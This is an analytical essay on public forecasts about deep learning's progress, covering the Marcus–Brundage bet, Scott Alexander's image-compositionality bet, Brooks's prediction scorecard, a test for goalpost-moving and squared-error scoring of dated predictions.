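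Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years was specific, and it was wrong. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* doesn't mention Hinton, but it suggests two relevant causes of such errors. The first is that neural network researchers had proved skeptics wrong so often that they tended to dismiss warnings from outsiders. The second is that they knew little about the professions they expected to replace.

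Musk also made a specific forecast. In 2024 he said that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. "Smarter" is hard to define, but in October 2025 the best agent matched professionals on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If "probably" means 70% and the forecast is scored as wrong, his squared error is 0.49, the same as Marcus's if "may" means 70%.

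Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind, wrote on 14 May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was responding to an opinion piece in The Next Web that doubted whether Gato was a step towards AGI. But in the full thread, which The Next Web printed, he counted "smarter memory", more types of input, greater efficiency and "INNOVATIVE DATA" as scaling problems, along with bigger models. He said that these problems needed research, and gave the example of S4, a network design for handling long sequences. He thought "philosophy about symbols" was unnecessary.

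Marcus nicknamed this position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". At first he conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that bigger models weren't enough. He was less careful in a later post, where he summarised the argument as a need for "more data, more efficiencies, bigger servers". By 2025 he was quoting the thread only as far as "compute efficient", as an example of the belief that more data and more chips would be enough.

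De Freitas's forecast has no date, and almost nothing could refute it, since better memory, new kinds of data and more efficient methods would all count as scale. He also wrote that symbols are "tools in the world" that large networks can create and manipulate. A coding agent that runs Python, or Claude writing a proof in Lean, fits that description well. Both systems also fit Marcus's forecast, given his broad definition of a hybrid, so the two men can cite the same evidence despite their fierce disagreement.

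On 14 November 2024, days after the reports of disappointing training runs, Altman posted his best-known forecast, "there is no wall". O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, took him to mean that AI would keep advancing towards superhuman abilities and beyond. Less than eight hours after the post, Marcus replied to Altman that companies were seeing diminishing returns "exactly as I warned in 2022", and asked, "If I am wrong, where is GPT-5?"

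Altman's post is as ambiguous as the title "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". If he meant that the field would not slow down, he has been right so far. If he meant that larger pretraining runs would keep producing leaps like GPT-4, GPT-4.5 counts against him. If he meant that current methods have no ceiling, nobody knows yet whether he is right. A scorer has to apply the same reading to both the post and Marcus's title, whether it is the one about the whole field, which favors Altman, or the one about pure scaling, which favors Marcus.

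Altman had been clearer a year earlier, at the Cambridge Union. He said the peak of the hill OpenAI was climbing was "still pretty far away", but "another breakthrough" would be needed for a system that could discover new physics. Marcus announced that Altman had "gone full Marcus". After a reader accused him of cherry-picking, Marcus conceded in the comments that Altman hadn't really done so, but called it "a big change".

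| Author and date | Wording or claim | Date or hedge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outperform radiologists | Within five years | Wrong on the date |
| de Freitas, May 2022 | "It's all about scale now!" | No date; broad meaning of "scale" | Open |
| Sutskever, 2023 | The current approach will go "really, really far" | No date; "quite likely" not the final form | Right so far on distance; open on the final form |
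| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | "Probably"; end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, November 2024 | "there is no wall" | None | Right so far on the rate; open on a ceiling |

### How "scaling" changed its meaning

Sutskever did more than almost anyone to promote scaling, but in 2023 he told Patel that the approach of the time probably wouldn't be the final form of AGI. He also said that training data would run out one day, and that by then researchers would need other ways of training models.

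In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the age of scaling had run roughly from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He said another hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. A year earlier he had told Reuters that the age of scaling was the 2010s, so even he doesn't date it consistently.

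Some people took the interview as a forecast that progress would stall. Sutskever clarified on X that current methods would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) says he "walks back" his comments. The interview supports his clarification fairly well. Like Marcus, he denied forecasting a slowdown but maintained that current methods have a limit. Unlike Marcus, he did so within days and hadn't written that the trouble had "already" begun.

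The meaning of "scaling" changed over these years. Kaplan and colleagues used it in 2020 to mean increasing model size, data and training compute. In late 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, pointed to extra computing time per question as the next major development. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* answered reports of a plateau by noting that pretraining is only one part of developing a model. By November 2025 Sutskever thought, judging by what people were saying on Twitter, that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He described this as a change from one type of scaling to another, but then said he "wouldn't even call it scaling."

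Using "scaling" more broadly isn't dishonest, and de Freitas was already doing so in May 2022. But a proponent who forecast in 2020 that pure scaling would reach some level gets no credit if a reasoning model reaches it.

In February 2025, Marcus called extra computing time "a new thing to try to scale" in Fortune, and in his newsletter he counted it among the "new techniques" he had said the field would need. The two descriptions are compatible, because a technique can be new one year and scale well the next. To judge a charge of goalpost-moving, it is more useful to check what the forecaster had ruled out beforehand. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) asks where AI would be if researchers had said three years earlier, before reasoning models and tool use, that they needed nothing else. It also quotes the researcher John Schulman's more modest view that "it's hard to know what we need".

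### A test for goalpost-moving

It's easy to accuse someone of moving the goalposts, so the charge needs strict conditions. A skeptic is guilty if all three of these are true:

1. The skeptic had accepted an earlier test.
2. An AI system had passed that test or was about to.
3. The skeptic replaced it with a harder test and presented the new one as the original.

A proponent who moves the goalposts does so in the opposite direction. They replace a forecast that has failed or is about to fail with an easier one, such as the same achievement at a later date, and present the new forecast as the original.

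Openly replacing a bad test doesn't count as moving the goalposts. In the Turing test, for example, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and Marcus complained in his 2022 essay that chatbots could game it by acting paranoid or uncooperative. That is a good reason to drop the test, as long as the critic gives it openly and would have raised the same objection if the chatbots were failing.

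People can also revise their expectations openly. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitting that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had dismissed the idea that human-level AI would emerge once computers were powerful enough as one of the stupidest he had ever heard.

It also isn't goalpost-moving when different critics set different tests. Browning and LeCun told the history of neural networks as a series of walls that turned out to be hurdles. In the 1960s networks couldn't handle non-linear functions. Later they were too hard to train, then they lacked data and computing power, and then they needed too many hand-labelled examples. By 2022 the supposed wall was symbolic reasoning. These objections came from different people over some sixty years, although listing them together makes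 it sound as if one opponent kept changing the demand. Marcus had been raising the problem of symbols since his 2001 book.

Browning and LeCun concluded that bets against deep learning had failed in the past. Marcus called this a weak induction and pointed out that start-up valuations had also kept rising until they stopped. The induction did well as a forecast that progress would continue, but it gave no reason to think that networks would overcome the symbol problem without outside tools.

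### Pinker and Aaronson

Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published an exchange in which the psychologist Steven Pinker himself raised the charge of goalpost-moving. Marcus and Davis had been collecting GPT-3's blunders, and Pinker asked whether they would just be moving the goalposts if they kept finding new ones in each new model.

Pinker's answer depends on separating two questions. One is the scientific question of whether people produce language the way GPT-3 does. He saw the blunders as ways to test that hypothesis rather than as "benchmarks or long bets". He also had other evidence against it, since GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become pretty good at language after three years. He argued that scientists shouldn't rely on one test for such a question, because they need more sensitive tests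 as they learn more.

The other question is whether making such models larger is the way to build better AI. Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the previous one's blunders, but he conceded that it might.

His defence works well for the scientific question. Marcus and Davis hadn't promised to accept GPT-3 as a model of the human mind once it stopped making certain mistakes, so they had no test to replace. It doesn't work for the engineering question. Someone who says that bigger models will keep making the same kind of mistake is making a forecast, and has to say before the next model comes out which mistakes count. If new mistakes are evidence for the forecast, fixes to old ones have to count at least a little against it.

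Aaronson didn't press the charge of goalpost-moving. He joked that both sides agreed that GPT-3 was astonishing and that it was only a text-prediction engine, and differed only in which fact they put first. He and Pinker disagreed more seriously about whether "general intelligence" means anything. Aaronson proposed that an AI would count as superintelligent if it said whatever Einstein would say but thought a thousand times faster. Pinker rejected this test, saying that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein" and that Einstein's proposals for world peace weren't very practical. This wasn't goalpost-moving, because Pinker had never accepted the test and no machine was close to passing it.

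### Three accusations tested

Opponents accuse Marcus of forecasting a slowdown and, when none came, saying he had only meant that scaling wouldn't reach AGI. He did forecast a slowdown, in the essay's title and in the sentence with "already", and GPT-4 showed that he was wrong. The AGI claim is also much harder for his opponents to refute. But he didn't move the goalposts, because that claim was in the essay from the beginning and he repeated it before GPT-4 came out. His account of his record is still misleading, because he now describes the essay as if it had contained only the AGI claim.

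Marcus came closer to moving the goalposts with his question about GPT-5. In November 2024 he treated the model's absence as evidence for his view, which implies that its release would be evidence against that view. Three months later he wrote that there was still no system that "would really merit the name of GPT-5". This wording allowed him to reject any model OpenAI released under that name. If he had used it to dismiss the real GPT-5 while claiming to apply his original test, he would have met all three conditions.

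Marcus makes a similar charge against LeCun in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, saying that LeCun denied in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, then switched in December of that year to dismissing language models at every opportunity. The charge fails because LeCun had already forecast a ceiling for text-trained models in January 2022 and called scaling insufficient in May and June. He became much more outspoken after December, but a person can believe that language models have a ceiling and that deep learning isn't slowing down.

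A stronger charge against LeCun concerns his and Browning's claim that everyone in deep learning agreed on the need for symbol manipulation. In 2018 LeCun had called Marcus's defence of symbols "mostly wrong". Christopher Manning, a professor of AI at Stanford, sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position and asked whether the claim had been true a decade earlier, or was true even when they made it. LeCun presented a fairly new consensus as an old one. But he wasn't escaping a failed forecast, and he still opposed building symbols in by hand.

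Hinton meets more of the conditions than either of them. His forecast about radiologists failed, and he later narrowed it to image analysis, an easier task than the whole job. But most of this was open revision, because he admitted his errors at the same time, and anyone reading his explanation learns that the original forecast was different.

### Talking about different systems

The two sides often describe systems from different years, which explains some of the disagreement without either side having moved the goalposts. A skeptic says that current models can't do something, a proponent answers that models soon will, and both may be right. Pinker wrote in June 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off how well it could imitate one. That was a present-limit claim, so the release of ChatGPT five months later doesn't make it wrong.

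The two sides also judged progress by different standards. Gwern compared a small text generator from 2015 with PaLM and Flamingo, two large Google models from early 2022, and suspected that many skeptics hadn't absorbed how much the field had progressed. Marcus counted the mistakes the same two models still made.

This can't explain the whole dispute. Marcus wrote that no single approach would "ever" be enough, and de Freitas wrote that solving the problems of scale would deliver AGI. Both were talking about the future, and they disagreed about how to reach AGI. But people also argue over the word "wall" when they agree on the substance. Under a post about Musk's meme, a reader told Marcus that neural networks "are not hitting a wall", but added that high-level reasoning wasn't one of their strengths and that "we need a lot more". Marcus replied that this sounded like a restatement of his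 2018 article.

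## Bets, dated forecasts and who does the scoring

In November 2024, Marcus asked Altman where GPT-5 was without having said what a model would have to do to deserve the name. A bet avoids this problem if both sides agree on the test, the deadline and the judge before either knows the result. Since 2022, skeptics and proponents have made several bets, as well as dated forecasts that nobody bet against. These are much easier to score than the essays, though nearly all still contain a word or two that people can argue about.

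### Five pictures, three years

One of these bets, for $100, ran its full term. In 2022 image generators often mixed up the parts of a description, as when DALL-E put a beagle's pink harness on a squirrel. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a few more months of research to fix such errors. A commenter called Vitor thought a true solution might be as hard as building general intelligence.

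Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives the terms of Scott Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, he and his opponent would give the best available image generator five descriptions and have it draw ten images for each. One description was of a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

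Allowing ten attempts made the test much easier to pass, even for a model that couldn't draw the scene reliably. A model that draws a scene correctly one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10).

Alexander declared victory that September because, by his count, Google's Imagen had passed three of the five prompts. But Imagen did not produce pictures of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he gave it the benefit of the doubt on whether one robot was a farmer. His readers objected. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that pays people to label and rate data, had his staff judge the same pictures, and they passed Imagen on only one prompt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they found no clear bell on the llama's tail and thought the red basketball looked more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed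 to wait.

Chen's team tried again in January 2024, when DALL-E 3 passed two of the prompts. The page for Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows forecasters giving a win a 90% chance, for a squared error of 0.81. Even these short prompts needed interpretation. One was "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat". Chen explains in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that his staff had to decide who was wearing the hat, and chose the cat.

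On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o passed all five. Gwern ruled for Alexander and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed mastery of compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. When he asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other characters, it failed four times in a row. Marcus has the stronger argument, because Alexander's victory post says he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", a much broader claim than the terms he had agreed to.

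The terms also didn't specify a method. DALL-E 2 generated images by gradually removing noise, while GPT-4o's image generator is auto-regressive. The result therefore doesn't show whether scaling up the 2022 design would have been enough.

### Marcus's five tasks

Marcus had proposed a much bigger bet on 31 May 2022, the day after Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 at even odds. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

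- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert, without merely joining existing libraries together;
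- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the listed tasks. The bet is far more precise than the Nautilus essay of eleven weeks earlier, but it tests a different claim. The list covers AI of any design, so if a hybrid of neural networks and symbols passed three tasks, Marcus would lose the bet even though the result would support his essay.

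In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report that other experts soon raised the stake fivefold, but that Musk hadn't answered. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, with an investor adding to the stake. An offer that nobody accepts is only a dated forecast, whatever the stake. The 2022 letter left the two sides to agree on the ground rules, so nobody has defined the tasks further or appointed a judge. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "in 2029" could mean the first day of the year or the last.

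In June 2024 Marcus amended the letter to require that a single system do all three tasks. This makes the test harder, but he marked the addition with a date and italics, and it fits a bet about *general* intelligence.

### The bet with Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The odds are 10 to 1. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice.

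At those odds, Brundage should expect to profit only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Below that, the bet favors Marcus, so he could accept it even if he expected to lose. The two men added a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Four of the original five tasks are on the new list.

| Item | May 2022 | December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
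| Film | Say accurately what is going on | Also follow plot twists, know when to laugh and summarise without spoilers; film new to the system | Harder |
| Novel | Reliably answer questions beyond the literal text | The same for new novels, without reading reviews | Slightly harder; clearer |
| Cooking | Competent in an arbitrary kitchen | Dropped | Removed |
| Code | More than 10,000 bug-free lines | Same wording | None |
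| Proofs | Arbitrary proofs | Footnote sets a test on 20 papers that build on results already in computer-readable form | Easier; clearer |
| New tasks | None | Biographies and obituaries, unfamiliar video games, legal briefs, and prize-calibre books, screenplays and discoveries | Harder overall |
| Needed to win | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 | Harder |
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 | About two years earlier |

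Four of Marcus and Brundage's tasks are at the limit of what the most capable people can do: the books, the screenplays, the discoveries and the proofs. An AI that did all the others would have completed only six, so it would also need at least two of these four. The proofs were the only task this hard on the 2022 list, and an AI could fail at them and still meet the threshold.

The bet was therefore much harder for AI to win, and Marcus disclosed most of the reasons. He and Brundage explained that they had dropped physical tasks because progress in hardware was hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They also acknowledged making the proof test easier. They named lists from 2023 and 2024 as their sources but didn't mention the 2022 list or its lower threshold. These changes don't meet the earlier test for goalpost-moving, because Marcus and Brundage didn't present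 the new bet as the old one. Marcus would be moving the goalposts if a system passed three of the original five tasks and he replied that it hadn't passed eight of ten.

### Where the tasks stand in late 2026

No panel has ruled on any of the tasks, so the table gives estimates.

| Task | State in late 2026 | Wording open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Plausible | "Know when to laugh" |
| Novel | Probably met for most questions | "Reliably" |
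| Cooking (2022 only) | Not met | "Competent", "arbitrary" |
| Biographies and obituaries | Plausible if the system checks its sources | "Engaging", "obvious" errors |
| Unfamiliar video games | Unsettled | "Almost any", "master the basics" |
| Legal briefs | Plausible if a program checks that every case exists | "Cogent, persuasive" |
| Code | Met for length, disputed for quality | "Reliably", "bug-free" |
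| Pulitzer-calibre books | No accepted example | "Calibre" |
| Oscar-calibre screenplays | No accepted example | "Calibre" |
| Nobel-calibre discoveries | Candidates in mathematics | "Little or no human involvement" |
| Proofs | Nearly met | "Arbitrary" |

The best evidence concerns proofs. *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model took 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Few proofs are harder. But "arbitrary" requires success on whichever proof someone picks, and judging that takes a failure rate, which one famous theorem can't provide. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI hadn't given a failure rate for the model behind its large October release of new results.

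A computer check can also pass a proof of the wrong statement. 新智元 recounts that an AI told the physicist Stephen Wolfram his proof had passed, but he then found that it had proved something else. A judge would have to confirm that each translated theorem means the same as the original. The footnote in the Brundage bet partly addresses this by requiring 20 successes out of 20, but it leaves the limit on how much extra reading a proof may require as "N [TBA]".

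AI can now write programs as long as the coding test requires. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu says that getting a new text search engine now takes only a few minutes of human time, where he thinks it would once have cost a seven-figure sum. But Luu is an expert, and he doesn't say the engine is free of bugs. Professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug either, so a strict judge could fail AI on a test that almost any human would fail.

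The cooking task is the furthest off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in the summer of 2026, that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home, let alone cook in one.

Without the cooking task, AI needs three of the remaining four to beat the 2022 list, and at least three years remain if the deadline is the end of 2029. Marcus is likely to lose on those terms. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 97% chance that AI would achieve more than two of the five before 2030. His chances are much better in the bet with Brundage. Reviewing 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks "(or maybe any)". He wrote most of those tasks and can't say whether the count is zero or four, so the judges will need the broad discretion that the bet gives them.

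According to 新智元, the mathematician Christian Szegedy, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, set 2029 as his target for a superhuman AI mathematician, brought it forward to 2026 in a 2024 revision, and discussed a bet with Chollet and others that one would exist by June 2026. Most of the striking results on 新智元's list, including Fermat's Last Theorem, came between July and September 2026. Szegedy's forecast was a few months early or about right, depending on what "superhuman" means.

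### Brooks's thirty-two-year scorecard

Brooks had been making dated predictions for much longer. He once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, the day before Marcus's *Critical Appraisal* came out, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

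He has never changed the original wording, and adds comments in a separate column. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, shows these entries on deep learning:

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Academics start to grumble about deep learning's limits | By 2017 | "Already happening" (2018) |
| The technical press reports on those limits | By 2018 | None |
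| The popular press says the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | None |
| Investors realise they need more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | "A little cynical"; hard to date exactly (2018) |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Arrived in 2023: large language models (2024) |

The first four are about what people would say or believe, so they could all come true while deep learning kept improving. Press coverage from 2018 and 2019 broadly supports the second, but it is hard to say how many newspaper stories would satisfy the third.

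Brooks's verdict on his fifth prediction is too generous. He correctly predicted that something big would arrive in 2023 at the earliest and that researchers had already published the key idea, which turned out to be the transformer paper of 2017. But he had specified something "beyond deep learning", and large language models are deep learning, so a strict scorer would leave the prediction open until 2027. In his 2026 summary, Brooks left out those words and described the forecast as "something new and big", although the original wording appears further down the same page.

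He sometimes scores himself more harshly than an outsider might. He had predicted a conversational agent with long-term context and given the date as "Deployed systems: 2025". In January 2026 he called this too optimistic because language models lacked a proper memory of past events. ChatGPT had been able to draw on earlier conversations since 2024, so a lenient judge could have counted the prediction as correct. The entry also has none of his labels, so "2025" could mean either by 2025 or no earlier than 2025.

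Brooks has changed some of his rules openly. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he introduced a category for events that only look like the predicted one, such as driverless taxis that get advice from remote staff. This category protects his forecasts that driverless taxis would take longer. In the summer of 2026 he relaxed the rule, to his own disadvantage, for one prediction, that 50 big American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and agreed to count services with remote help.

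He also settled seven predictions early that summer, six of which have the form "no earlier than". Such a forecast can fail only if something arrives too soon, so it is still right if the thing never arrives. He concedes this about his dates for people on Mars, which he calls wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong". A pessimist can accumulate many successes this way, so a fair summary would count "no earlier than" forecasts separately.

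### Marking one's own work

Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Someone who was 90% sure of each would expect about 15. But the count doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. The first outcome he mentions is that AGI didn't arrive, which most researchers would have predicted for any single year. Another is that GPT-5 was "underwhelming", which depends on the scorer's judgment. GPT-5 was well ahead of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but many users had expected more.

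To his credit, Marcus admitted a miss and predicted that he would do worse in 2026. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but added that "valuations may go up before they fall", so the forecast is compatible with any share price in 2026.

In a few cases, a forecaster and an outsider scored the same material. Alexander gave Imagen three out of five, and Surge AI's staff gave it one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil counted 86% of a set of his predictions as correct, while Luu counted 7% of the same set. Outsiders aren't always stricter. Alexander gave a later version of Imagen three, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four after looking at fewer images. An outsider has no stake in the result, which helps most when the prediction's wording leaves little to interpret.

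Luu's audit of Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is close to collapse, shows how an outsider can score someone's predictions. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, right or wrong, and then read the linked posts himself because ChatGPT sometimes misread them. He left out untestable predictions and those not yet due. He also disclosed his investments and his earlier opinions about AI. For example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

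Luu also left out forecasts that were almost bound to come true, such as Zitron's that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A critic on Reddit had scored it as a failed prediction of collapse. Luu corrected that mistake but rightly didn't count the forecast as a success, because near-certainties can make a poor record look good. If someone makes ten forecasts at 99% and all of them fail, their average squared error is 0.98. Adding ninety near-certainties that come true would lower it to about 0.10, well below the 0.25 they would get by forecasting 50% every time.

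The audit has weaknesses. Zitron gave no probabilities, so Luu inferred them from Zitron's rhetoric and treated insults as a sign of near-certainty. Luu was the only scorer and clearly disliked the material. He expected his post to contain several errors, and after publication he corrected one, having mistaken a prediction about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5. He thought a team of independent raters would do better.

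### Should a precise failure earn more credit than a vague success?

Luu noticed that Zitron came to doubt whether it was useful "to attach things to time" and then made fewer dated predictions. That was a sensible response to being scored, since only people who give dates and numbers can be plainly wrong. Forecasters will learn to be vague if critics mock them only for missed dates.

Some people therefore think that a precise forecast that fails deserves more credit than a vague one that survives. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory has more content the more it rules out, and the same is true of forecasts. Chollet wrote in 2017 that no deep learning model would turn product descriptions into code. He was wrong, but readers learned something about deep learning from the failure. No outcome could have done much to test Marcus's remark that scaling laws "might not hold forever".

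The obvious objection to giving credit for precision is that naming a date takes little effort. Musk put a date on AI smarter than any human, and it is hard to see why he should get credit for a forecast that was wrong. A false date can also do more harm than a vague warning, because people plan around it.

The squared-error score can show whether precise forecasts were also accurate. Lower scores are better, and giving every prediction a 50% chance scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster makes ten dated predictions at 70%. If seven come true, the average error is 0.21, slightly better than guessing even though three forecasts failed. If only four come true, it is 0.33, and readers would have done better to ignore the forecasts. A second forecaster's ten vague predictions cannot be scored, so they give no evidence of accuracy. A forecaster whose predictions can be proved wrong deserves some credit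 for accountability, but deserves credit for accuracy only if those predictions, taken together, beat guessing.

Precise terms also make it easier to admit defeat. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu bet against the view that dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose and conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Both put their concessions at the top of the original post. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had helped refine the proof task for Marcus and Brundage, made a bet in 2025 about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He has since conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (2026).

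A good definition can also protect a forecaster from an unfair score. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the researcher Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He defined the hardest problem as usually the sixth, with rules for exceptions. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal score without solving the sixth problem. Someone who remembered only that Christiano had doubted AI at the Olympiad might have marked him wrong. His squared error on the hardest-problem forecast is 0.0016, and a forecast about medals would have to be scored separately.

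### A forecast that reads only one way

The disputes over these bets suggest what a forecast has to specify. The image bet lacked a rule against training on the test, Marcus's tasks lack pass marks, and Brooks's "next big thing" lacks a judge who could say whether it went beyond deep learning. This template covers all three:

> From [start date] to [end date], [named method, including what it may and may not use] will [gain less than / stay below] [number] on [measure], according to [published source or judge]. Tests that developers could have trained on [count / don't count]. My probability is [number].

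"Deep learning is hitting a wall" can be restated as a forecast in two ways. The probabilities below are invented, since Marcus gave none, and both versions are dated 10 March 2022, when his essay came out.

The first claim is about the rate of progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The best score by a large language model had risen from 44% for GPT-3 in September 2020 to 60% for Gopher in December 2021, or about 13 points a year.

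> There is a 70% probability that the best published MMLU score by any language model, given five worked examples, will rise by less than 13 points between 10 March 2022 and 10 March 2024. A model doesn't count if its developer reports that training on the questions raised its score.

Under this forecast, progress would slow to less than half its earlier pace. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, a gain of 26 points in a year, so the forecast would have failed, with a squared error of 0.49.

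The second is a ceiling claim. It borrows the five tasks that Marcus published that May and gives them a pass mark.

> By 31 December 2029, no single system that relies only on neural networks, whatever their size or training, will pass three of Marcus's five tasks. The system may write out its reasoning but may not run program code or consult a proof checker while it works. A pass means succeeding in 95 of 100 trials that three agreed judges choose after the developer has finished the system. This forecast has an 80% probability of being correct.

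Scorers stop waiting at the end of 2029. A system that passed before then would refute the claim at once, but if none has passed by then, the limit could still turn out to be temporary. A model that wrote programs without running anything could refute the claim, but a coding agent that tests its programs as it writes them could not. GPT-4 would have refuted the first forecast within a year without affecting the second.
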